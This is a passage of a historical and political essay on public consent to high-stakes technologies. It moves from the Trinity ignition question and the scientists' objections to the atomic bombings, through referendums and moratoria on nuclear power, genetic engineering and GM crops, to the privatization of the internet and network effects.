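The test also raised the question, which concerned everyone on Earth, of whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. The physicist Edward Teller had put this question to a small group at Berkeley in 1942. He worried that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make others fuse too. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, described the discussion in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

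J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took the question to Arthur Compton, his superior and the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Teller recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that Compton took it very seriously. Bethe worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". The physicist Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

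Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in report LA-602, which they finished in August 1946, a year after the test. They asked whether a region of very hot air could produce energy faster than it lost it. Where they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react nearly every time they collide with enough energy, and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts.

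They compared this gain with the energy that hot electrons give off as radiation. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. That temperature is more than a thousand times higher than the temperature inside an atomic bomb.

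A small pocket of hot air would not be enough, because the particles would carry energy out of it. The report considers a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to 10 MeV would take 1.5 × 10 × 4 × 10³¹ = 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus splits, so a bomb would have to split more than a million kilograms, while the Trinity bomb split little more than one.

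The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also noted "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and asked for more work on the problem.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

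Bethe was right about the physics, but a few physicists decided for everyone how sure was sure enough. If Compton did set the limit that Buck reported, he was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that the scientists raised the matter with the president. According to Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, Hitler did hear of a similar possibility and was "plainly not delighted".

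Outsiders had some reason to want a say, because weapons scientists could be badly wrong about a new reaction. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* reports that the scientists expected an explosion of four to six megatons and got about fourteen. They had overlooked how one form of lithium in the bomb would behave. Fallout poisoned several hundred people, including Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An error of this size would not have mattered in the ignition calculation, which had a far larger margin of safety, but nobody outside the project could have known that in 1945.

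### Scientists who objected

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) to the War Department. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control. They proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then offer to give up using the weapon if other countries did the same and accepted effective controls, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020).

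Franck's committee also doubted that Americans would approve of being the first to use such a weapon if they knew what it did to civilians. The committee was appealing to hypothetical consent, because it could not legally tell the public enough to find out what people actually thought.

Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised the Interim Committee on whether to demonstrate the bomb. They could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. A demonstration bomb might have failed, and Japan's leaders might not have been impressed by one that worked. The government classified the Franck Report as top secret and released it only years later, according to CERN Courier.

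The physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted much of Einstein's 1939 letter, tried to reach the president directly. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) begins by mentioning discoveries "of which the people of the United States are not aware". He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had rejected them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held the petition back until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

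Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists, and the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, held it in July. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes how section chiefs showed the questions to staff members one at a time, then returned the papers so that Daniels could destroy them. Of about 250 eligible scientists, 150 took part.

| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
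|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way that would end the war with fewest American military casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
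| Keep the bomb secret and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll That Manhattan Project Scientists* notes that people have used the results of the scientists' poll to support whatever they already believed. About 87% chose an option that allowed military use, but 83% wanted a demonstration first. The most popular answer was ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty bay or a city. Compton reported the result on 24 July, and the order to drop the bombs went out the next day.

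Asking the American public might not have changed the decision. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. This is weak evidence of what an informed public would have said beforehand, because they knew little about radiation sickness and were judging a weapon that seemed to have just won the war. American approval also could not have answered the objections of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the bombs killed more than 100,000 people. Governments do not ask for an enemy's consent in war. The law of war is supposed to protect enemy civilians, and that protection should not depend on how the attacker's public votes.

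### The attempt at international control

The Chicago scientists had worried most about an arms race, and in 1946 the American government seriously tried to prevent one. In March a group led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as an adviser, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. If a country seized a plant to make bombs, the others would have time to respond.

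The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all the bombs first, which would have ended the American monopoly before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

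In 1965 someone asked Oppenheimer about starting talks with the Soviets to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes his reply that it was "twenty years too late" and that "it should have been done the day after Trinity". Talks in 1945 might still have failed, since within weeks of Hiroshima Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. But only one country had the weapon then, so an agreement would have required much less disarmament than one would now.

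### Whether anyone could uninvent the bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented in a 1995 study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach someone else to ride. Libraries can preserve the physics of the bomb indefinitely, but the skills needed to build one are lost unless people pass them on. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that after a break of perhaps two generations, engineers would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it.

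MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and examined how countries built their first bombs. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Trinity bomb, which it set out to copy. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the Soviets still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Much of that time went on producing plutonium, but the Soviets also had to develop many practical skills for themselves.

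Iraq bought advanced equipment from Western companies and thoroughly searched the published literature, but by 1991, after some 15 years of trying, it still had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled people. One of its designs was so unstable that an inspector considered it dangerous to drop.

Even the United States has lost some of these skills. In 2009 government auditors reported that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank, a classified material for its warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Relearning the process took years. The country last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) quotes a former Los Alamos official's view that it would have to reinvent testing, not simply resume it.

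MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which the first builders did not. Engineers could bring relevant skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives. A group that bought plutonium or enriched uranium might also build a crude bomb without much of the expertise that governments have needed.

An experiment in the 1960s supports these doubts. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public information. In less than three years they produced a design that officials thought would probably work. But they never had to build it, and the missing skills would matter most at that stage.

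Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* presents both the writer Jonathan Schell's view that the knowledge cannot be erased and a warning that a former nuclear power would struggle to relearn weapons design. Both are right. The physics is permanent, but if skills had decayed and inspectors controlled the fuel, a country that wanted to rearm might need years, and others might notice. Ritchie likewise argues that governments can make disarmament harder to reverse but never guarantee that it will last. These barriers to rearming cannot develop while nine countries keep paying people to practise weapons design.

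South Africa has come closest to reversing the decision. Its white minority government secretly built six bombs, took them apart in 1990 and 1991, and told the public in 1993. Most South Africans could not vote during this period, so they had no say in building the bombs or giving them up. The programme was small, which made dismantling easier. Even so, the country kept much of the enriched uranium and still had people who knew how to use it.

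### Guardians and consent

Governments kept making decisions about nuclear weapons in private after the war, when wartime secrecy could no longer explain it. In January 1947 Clement Attlee and a few British ministers decided to build a bomb without telling Parliament or the full cabinet. In the United States, a committee of scientific advisers led by Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Their advice was secret, and the public heard of Truman's decision to go ahead only after he made it in January 1950.

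The political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of rule guardianship, after the wise rulers in Plato's *Republic*. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he argued that Americans had in effect handed the most important decisions about these weapons to a small group of experts and officials. Guardians would deserve this power only if they had better moral judgement and more technical knowledge than other people, and could be trusted to serve the public. Dahl denied that knowing more about warheads and missiles qualifies experts to decide, for example, how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill to deter an attack.

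His distinction also applies to the ignition problem. Bethe was far better able than any voter to calculate whether the air would burn, but he had no special ability to decide what chance of killing everyone was worth taking.

Governments choose their weapons, targets and launch rules years in advance, so voters could have a say in them even though a president facing incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond. A stronger objection to Dahl is that voters may know too little to choose well, and the 1945 Gallup poll does not prove that they would have been more cautious than the experts. Dahl thought governments should help citizens understand the issues, and suggested that randomly chosen groups could study them on everyone's behalf.

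The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with government by consent. A conventional war requires many soldiers, who can resist or refuse to fight, but a few people can launch a nuclear attack that kills millions. Scarry argues that this bypasses two parts of the American constitution: the power of Congress to declare war and the right to bear arms, which she reads as a way of distributing military power among the people.

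Her reading of the right to bear arms is disputed, and presidents have also fought long conventional wars without a declaration from Congress. Conscripts do not freely consent to fight either. A declaration would not have prevented Hiroshima, since Congress had already declared war on Japan. But she identifies a real loss, because soldiers who obey an order can still stop obeying a week later if the war looks wrong to them, while nobody can undo a missile launch.

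### What later publics could change

The 1954 Pacific test led to protests around the world, partly because people could measure the fallout in milk and in children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop testing in the atmosphere. They moved their tests underground, so the treaty reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine.

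The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and roughly 12,000 in 2026. Mass protests in the 1980s put pressure on leaders, although the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. The remaining warheads are enough to kill a large share of humanity. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

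Later generations have therefore been able to decide how many weapons exist and where governments test them. In 2017, most countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear states has joined it. A single country can disarm, as South Africa did, but its people still live under the threat of other countries' weapons.

The people near Trinity had to wait longest for any acknowledgement. In 1990 Congress passed a law that apologized to people harmed by nuclear testing and uranium mining and offered them compensation. The law covered people who lived downwind of the Nevada test site but left out those in New Mexico who had lived through the first test. Congress extended it to them in July 2025, offering $100,000 to those who had developed certain cancers. By then, 80 years after the test, many of the people who might have claimed were dead.

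## Cases since 1975 in which publics were asked or a technology was held back

Nobody asked the families near Trinity, or most of the people in the earlier cases, before a technology changed their lives. But since 1975, the residents of one American city and the voters of three European countries have had a say in whether to use a technology. Each decision covered one use in one territory, a smaller change than farming or industrialization.

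### Cambridge reviews genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique they call recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

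Harvard then planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at P3, the second strictest of four levels of containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. The local news site Cambridge Day reports that residents picketed city hall with signs that read "No Recombination Without Representation". On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and it later extended the pause.

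The city manager, James Sullivan, chose a board of residents to review the research, including a nun, a public health nurse, a structural engineer and a doctor. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a mix of supporters and opponents because each side would try to win over the neutral members. He wrote that he had also rejected a panel of experts because scientists were divided and few people who knew the subject had open minds. The board's task was to judge whether P3 research could harm public health in the city, not whether genetic engineering was a good idea.

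The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then passed the board's rules 9 to 0. Under Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), a laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure, and the most dangerous experiments remained illegal. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes one councillor, Barbara Ackerman, who doubted that a ban would have worked. "The city can't stop it", she said, and she predicted that scientists would carry on in basements in nearby Belmont.

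About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge, and according to Cambridge Day, recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis there or anywhere else. The geneticist George Church, who took part in the early research, complains that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. Even so, the review came closer to informed consent than any of the earlier transitions did. Ordinary residents spent 100 hours on the evidence, and elected councillors, who could have refused, then approved the work. But they could approve it only for Cambridge, and a dangerous bacterium could have spread beyond the city.

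### Austria votes against a finished power station

In the early 1970s few Austrians opposed the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Bayer reports in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that more than half of people in the region supported it and more than 30% were indifferent. The main parties, employers and unions had agreed on it among themselves. Opposition spread from 1975. The government's information campaign the next year helped it grow, because opponents filled the meetings and challenged the experts in front of journalists.

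By 1978 the opposition People's Party would no longer share responsibility for opening the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat who supported the plant, called a referendum so that his party would not have to decide alone. Polls predicted a clear Yes, but on 5 November 50.5% voted No, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Turnout was 64.1%, so only about a third of eligible voters had voted No.

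Party politics also affected the vote. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and this made members of the People's Party campaign harder for a No, according to the House of Austrian History's page *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*. Bayer thinks it mattered more that the People's Party never called for a Yes, so many of its pro-nuclear supporters stayed at home.

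Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December. But the owners kept the plant in working order, and both large parties accepted that a second referendum could overturn the first. Public opinion moved in favour of opening the plant. In March 1985 the Social Democrats failed to arrange another vote, and the owners agreed to wind up the company. By then the plant had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to NPP Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*. The Chernobyl disaster ended the argument a year later. Bayer concludes that Austria's firm opposition to nuclear power dates from then, not from the narrow 1978 vote.

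### Sweden votes to end nuclear power, then changes its mind

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, led Sweden's parliament to call a referendum on nuclear power. In March 1980 voters chose among three options, all of which would have ended its use eventually.

| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderates | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out as electricity needs allow | 18.9% |
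| 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with public ownership and more energy saving | 39.1% |
| 3 | Centre Party, Communists and Christian Democrats | Build no more, and close the six in operation within ten years | 38.7% |

Bergenäs, in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, calls the lack of a pro-nuclear option in the referendum a major flaw. A voter who wanted to keep nuclear power could only choose the slowest way of ending it. The result did not legally bind parliament, which set a deadline of 2010. None of the options had included that date, according to EBSCO's *Sweden and nuclear power*. Sweden then started six more reactors, and by 1985 it had twice as many as at the time of the vote.

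After Chernobyl, parliament decided that the first two reactors would close in 1995 and 1996. The energy minister called the decision "irrevocable", according to *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state-owned power company Vattenfall. Three years later, after industry and unions warned about the cost, politicians scrapped the dates. In 1997 parliament dropped the 2010 deadline too, though one reactor closed in 1999 and another in 2005. By 2009, 62% of Swedes supported nuclear power, and the prime minister said he did not feel committed to the 1980 result. The next year, parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones.

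Sweden now plans to expand nuclear power. In June 2026 the government agreed that the state would own 60% of a company planning three reactors beside the Ringhals plant, according to *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. In November the Centre Party, which had led the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s, agreed to join a coalition that promises to continue the expansion (Cunnane 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*).

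A government inquiry has also proposed paying compensation if later politicians stop a new reactor before it starts running (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas*, 2026). This would reassure investors, but it would also add to lock-in by making it more expensive for voters to change their minds again. Local people can still have some influence. In June 2026, 60.9% of voters in the municipality of Karlshamn opposed a proposed plant in an advisory referendum, and the company dropped the plan.

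### Switzerland's temporary ban

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional change by collecting 100,000 signatures. On 27 November 2005 they voted on a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. The government and parliament had recommended a No, according to CORDIS's *Switzerland votes in favour of five-year GM ban*, but 55.7% voted Yes on a turnout of 42%. The proposal won in all 26 cantons, and Swissinfo counts it as only the 15th such initiative to succeed in modern Swiss history. The ban allowed planting for research. GRAIN, in *Swiss vote for 5 year GM moratorium*, expected it to change very little in practice.

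Jefferson wanted laws to expire so that later generations could decide for themselves. The Swiss ban was set to expire after five years, but parliament has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2030, when it will have lasted 25 years. The lower house approved the latest extension by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025).

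Opponents could have forced a referendum on any of the extensions by collecting 50,000 signatures within a fixed period, but they did not. This silence comes much closer to meeting Simmons's conditions for tacit consent than a villager's purchase of bread does, because people had a deadline and a fairly easy way to object. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*, farmers' and consumers' organisations and all the cantons supported the first extension, while researchers opposed it.

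A ban can also create interests that help to preserve it. Swiss farmers hoped to sell their produce as free of genetic modification, and those who do may lose an advantage if the ban ends. But new EU rules put pressure on the ban. In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to rules that treat some crops from newer breeding techniques like conventional ones, according to DFG's *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026). Both supporters and opponents in Switzerland want their government to respond.

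### When scientists hold back

Researchers have sometimes held back a technology without a public vote. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Ian Wilmut, who led the work, and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch argued in 2001 that nobody should clone a human, because most cloned animals died early or had serious defects. Many governments banned human cloning. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

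A more recent case is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They urged researchers not to create any without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, which the group thought were probably at least a decade away.

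These cases are evidence that people can hold back a technology even when it looks possible. But the scientists acted on their own judgement and would not need the public's permission to resume if they changed their minds. The laws against cloning have some democratic authorization because elected parliaments passed them, while the call to avoid mirror life, however sensible, has none. Still, declining to create a dangerous organism needs less authorization than creating one, since it exposes nobody else to the danger.

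### Collingridge's control dilemma

People need to decide about a technology while they know enough and can still act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that such a time may never come. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and once the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Fossil fuels fit this control dilemma well. In 1908 Arrhenius expected warming to be pleasant, and by 1990, when governments had a clear warning, their economies depended on coal, oil and gas.

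Collingridge concluded that we should prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. The Cambridge ordinance took roughly this approach. It allowed moderately risky experiments, required laboratories to check whether bacteria were escaping in their workers' bodies, and set up a committee that could recommend changes to the rules.

The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Nottinghamshire's knitters saw early on what wide frames would do to their trade. Austria rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant after paying for it but before any town relied on its electricity. That was expensive, but far cheaper than closing a power station that homes and factories already needed.

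### Majority rule when nobody can undo the result

Even a well-timed vote leaves open whether a bare majority has the right to make an irreversible decision for everyone. West Germans argued about this in the early 1980s, amid large protests against nuclear power stations and new American missiles. Guggenberger and Offe (1984) collected essays from the debate in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy").

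Losers accept a vote partly because they may reverse it later, so critics of majority rule argued that a majority's authority weakens as its decisions become harder to undo. Suppose 51% of voters approve a reactor, and 20 years later 51% want to be rid of it. The second majority can close the reactor but cannot get rid of the waste, so the first majority has decided for both that there will be waste.

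On this view, Austria's 50.5% majority was a better basis for keeping the Zwentendorf nuclear plant closed than it would have been for opening it. A later vote could still have opened the plant, but it could not have removed the waste if the plant had already run.

One response is to require more than a bare majority for irreversible decisions. This need not be undemocratic. Bobbio (1981), in *Die Mehrheitsregel*, points out that majority rule is not unique to democracies, and that democracies do not use it for every collective decision. Many constitutions, for example, protect basic rights from a simple majority.

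If a technology needs two thirds of the vote, just over a third of voters can block it. Giving a minority that power makes sense only if waiting does less lasting harm than going ahead. But blocking a vaccine, for example, may cause deaths that approving it later can't reverse.

The argument also leaves open who should decide if the majority should not. According to the 2020 article *Democratic majority principle in trouble*, the philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether a benevolent tyrant might have to replace democratic institutions to avert a catastrophe. The article instead looks for prudent grounds on which a society might occasionally suspend majority rule. Somebody would still have to decide when those grounds applied, and people would disagree about that too.

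### What Germany's nuclear phase-out cost

Refusing a technology can also kill people. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the German government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors, and parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Germany held no referendum, so only elected representatives authorized the phase-out.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, first released in 2019, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to model how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They compared this with actual generation and found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

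"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" first put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, then at €3 to €8 billion a year in the version published in 2022. In both versions, most of the cost came from deaths caused by additional air pollution. The paper concluded that the benefits of closing the reactors, including a lower risk of accidents, were probably smaller than the costs.

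The number of deaths is uncertain because it depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise and on estimates of how deadly the pollution is. The deaths also resulted from giving up nuclear power while still burning a lot of coal, and many of these people would probably have lived if Germany had closed its coal plants first. Austria made a similar exchange when it built a coal power station at Dürnrohr, near Zwentendorf. The station burned coal until 2019. The economist Robin Hanson has since used nuclear power as an example in the debate about AI.

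### Refusing now and adopting later

These votes suggest that people can often revisit a decision to refuse a technology but often cannot undo its adoption. Cambridge lifted its moratorium after seven months. Sweden abandoned its phase-out, the Swiss parliament reconsiders its ban every few years, and Austrian politicians spent more than six years looking for a way to open Zwentendorf. But no vote can remove the carbon dioxide already in the air, or the need to feed a population that farming made possible. This is a reason to be more careful about adopting a technology than about postponing it, though how much more depends on what people lose by waiting.

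There are exceptions on both sides. Germany adopted nuclear power and later gave it up, though the waste remains. Refusals can also become harder to reverse over time. Zwentendorf's owners sold its fuel rods, and its trained staff found other jobs, some of them in Germany's nuclear industry, so opening the plant in the 1990s would have meant replacing much of what had been ready in 1978.

A country can also reconsider a refusal more easily when other countries have adopted the technology. The Swiss can study genetically modified crops in other countries, and Sweden can buy reactors from a British company. If every country had refused these technologies, there would be less evidence about their effects and fewer people who knew how to use them.

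Reversing a decision later does not recover the lost time. Sweden's parliament allowed new reactors in 2010, but the first will probably not produce electricity until the mid-2030s. A German vote to build reactors again would not undo the deaths caused by the extra coal smoke.

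## The internet, 1969 to 2026, individual choice without collective choice

Austrians and Swedes could vote on nuclear power because it came as a few large plants that somebody had to approve. The public never had a similar choice about the internet. Officials and legislators decided parts of it over about thirty years, mostly while few people used it, and billions of people then joined one at a time.

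### From a military experiment to private networks

In 1969 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, linked computers at four research sites in a network called ARPANET. Congress had approved the agency's budget, but nobody was deciding whether the public should have an internet. In 1982 ARPANET still connected military facilities to only 10 or 15 universities, according to testimony in *Management of NSF Network* (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992), and computer scientists and engineers were its only regular users.

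The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, set up a larger network called NSFNET in 1985. The foundation barred most for-profit activity from the network's backbone, the fast lines that joined the regional networks together. Universities could not even use the backbone to sell tickets to sports events.

The foundation first relaxed this ban in private. *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (Kesan and Shah, 2001) describes how the foundation agreed in September 1990 that ANS, the company about to run the backbone, could connect commercial customers. Neither side announced this, and the public learned of it about a year later, after a competitor asked for the documents. The foundation's inspector general found no record of why the decision was made and no sign that anyone had reviewed it, but did not object to commercial use itself. The foundation also changed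 its general rules around this time. Curran (2015) recalls in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* that he and his colleagues then stopped asking customers what research or teaching they wanted a connection for.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on NSFNET in March 1992, when the internet had about five million users worldwide. Most of the witnesses came from the National Science Foundation, network operators and universities, and argued largely about fair competition. In *Hearing on the Management and Operation of the NSFNet* (Schrader, 1992), William Schrader, who ran a rival of ANS, complained of "inappropriate privatization" through private agreements.

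Congress changed the law that October with a single sentence near the end of the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992*. The act mostly concerned training technicians at two-year colleges, and its title did not mention the internet. The sentence, headed "Administrative amendment", allowed the foundation to support networks that also carried a lot of other traffic, provided this tended to make them better for research and education. The Senate passed the act on 2 October and the House the next day.

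The foundation was more open about the final handover. It published a draft plan in June 1992 and received more than 240 pages of comments, mainly from companies that wanted more competition. Stephen Wolff (1993), its networking director, told a public mailing list that under the new plan it had "all but done away with" the limits on use. Private networks took over the ordinary traffic, and the foundation shut down its backbone on 30 April 1995. Someone who forwarded its press release, *NSFNET Backbone Decommissioned* (National Science Foundation, 1995), added "If you haven't noticed", apparently expecting that some readers had missed the shutdown.

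Kesan and Shah found "little public debate or opposition", partly because both main parties already wanted private companies to own the network. A few people proposed alternatives. Senator Daniel Inouye wanted to reserve part of the country's network capacity for noncommercial use. The journalist Gordon Cook, who had studied the network for a congressional research office, complained that a House subcommittee was making policy with "a relatively small group of interested parties". In *What Should We Plan Given the Dilemma of the Network?* (Cook, 1993), he suggested a public corporation whose 15 governors would represent groups such as schools, libraries and disabled users as well as companies.

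Cook also quoted a 1991 warning by Mitchell Kapor, who led the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for internet users' rights. Kapor expected networks to become the main way of taking part in education, commerce and entertainment, which would consign people without access to "second-class status forever". So at least one person involved foresaw the dependence years before most people went online. A corporation like Cook's would have brought more groups into the decisions, but its governors would not have been accountable to voters.

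### Section 230 and a declaration of independence

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 had far more democratic authorization. The House passed it by 414 votes to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5, and President Bill Clinton signed it on 8 February. Most of it dealt with competition between telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, but one short part, Section 230, did much to shape the internet.

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory message from one of its users, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. This gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Under Section 230, someone defamed in a message can sue whoever wrote it, but generally cannot sue the site that carried it. Sites can also remove messages in good faith without becoming liable for the ones they leave up. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube, which publish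 enormous amounts of user material, would have faced many more lawsuits without this protection.

Social media in its later form did not exist yet, so Congress could not have been approving it. Much of the public argument at the time was about another part of the act, which made it a crime to show children "indecent" material online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that ban in 1997 and left Section 230 in force.

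On the day Clinton signed the act, John Perry Barlow, a songwriter who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation with Kapor, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He reminded governments that their authority comes from the consent of the governed and told them, "You have neither solicited nor received ours."

Barlow had a point, since a user in Brazil had no vote for the American Congress whose laws would affect what she could read. But no users had elected Barlow either, as he more or less admitted. *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (Kende, 2015) puts the number of internet users in 1995 at 16 million, about 0.3% of the world's population. The other 99.7% had not agreed to live with whatever those users built. Barlow also called the network "an act of nature", although the American government had paid for much of its early development and had just decided who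 should own it.

### How joining becomes hard to refuse

Kende counted more than three billion internet users by 2015, and the UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated about six billion in 2025. Hardly any joined because a law required it.

Many online services become more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect. The first member of a messaging service has nobody to write to, while the hundredth can reach 99 people, so each person who joins gives the next a stronger reason to do so. Leaving also becomes harder, because anyone who quits alone loses touch with the members who stay.

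People who never joined can lose out too. If a football team starts arranging its matches in a group chat, a player without the app is worse off than when the captain telephoned everybody.

Banks, employers and governments add to this dependence by closing the alternatives. Suppose a bank branch costs £500,000 a year to run and serves 5,000 customers, or £100 each. If 4,000 of them start banking online, the branch costs £500 for each customer who remains, and the bank has a strong reason to close it. If it does, the remaining 1,000, who never chose online banking, must go online or travel further. The consumer group Which? says British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015.

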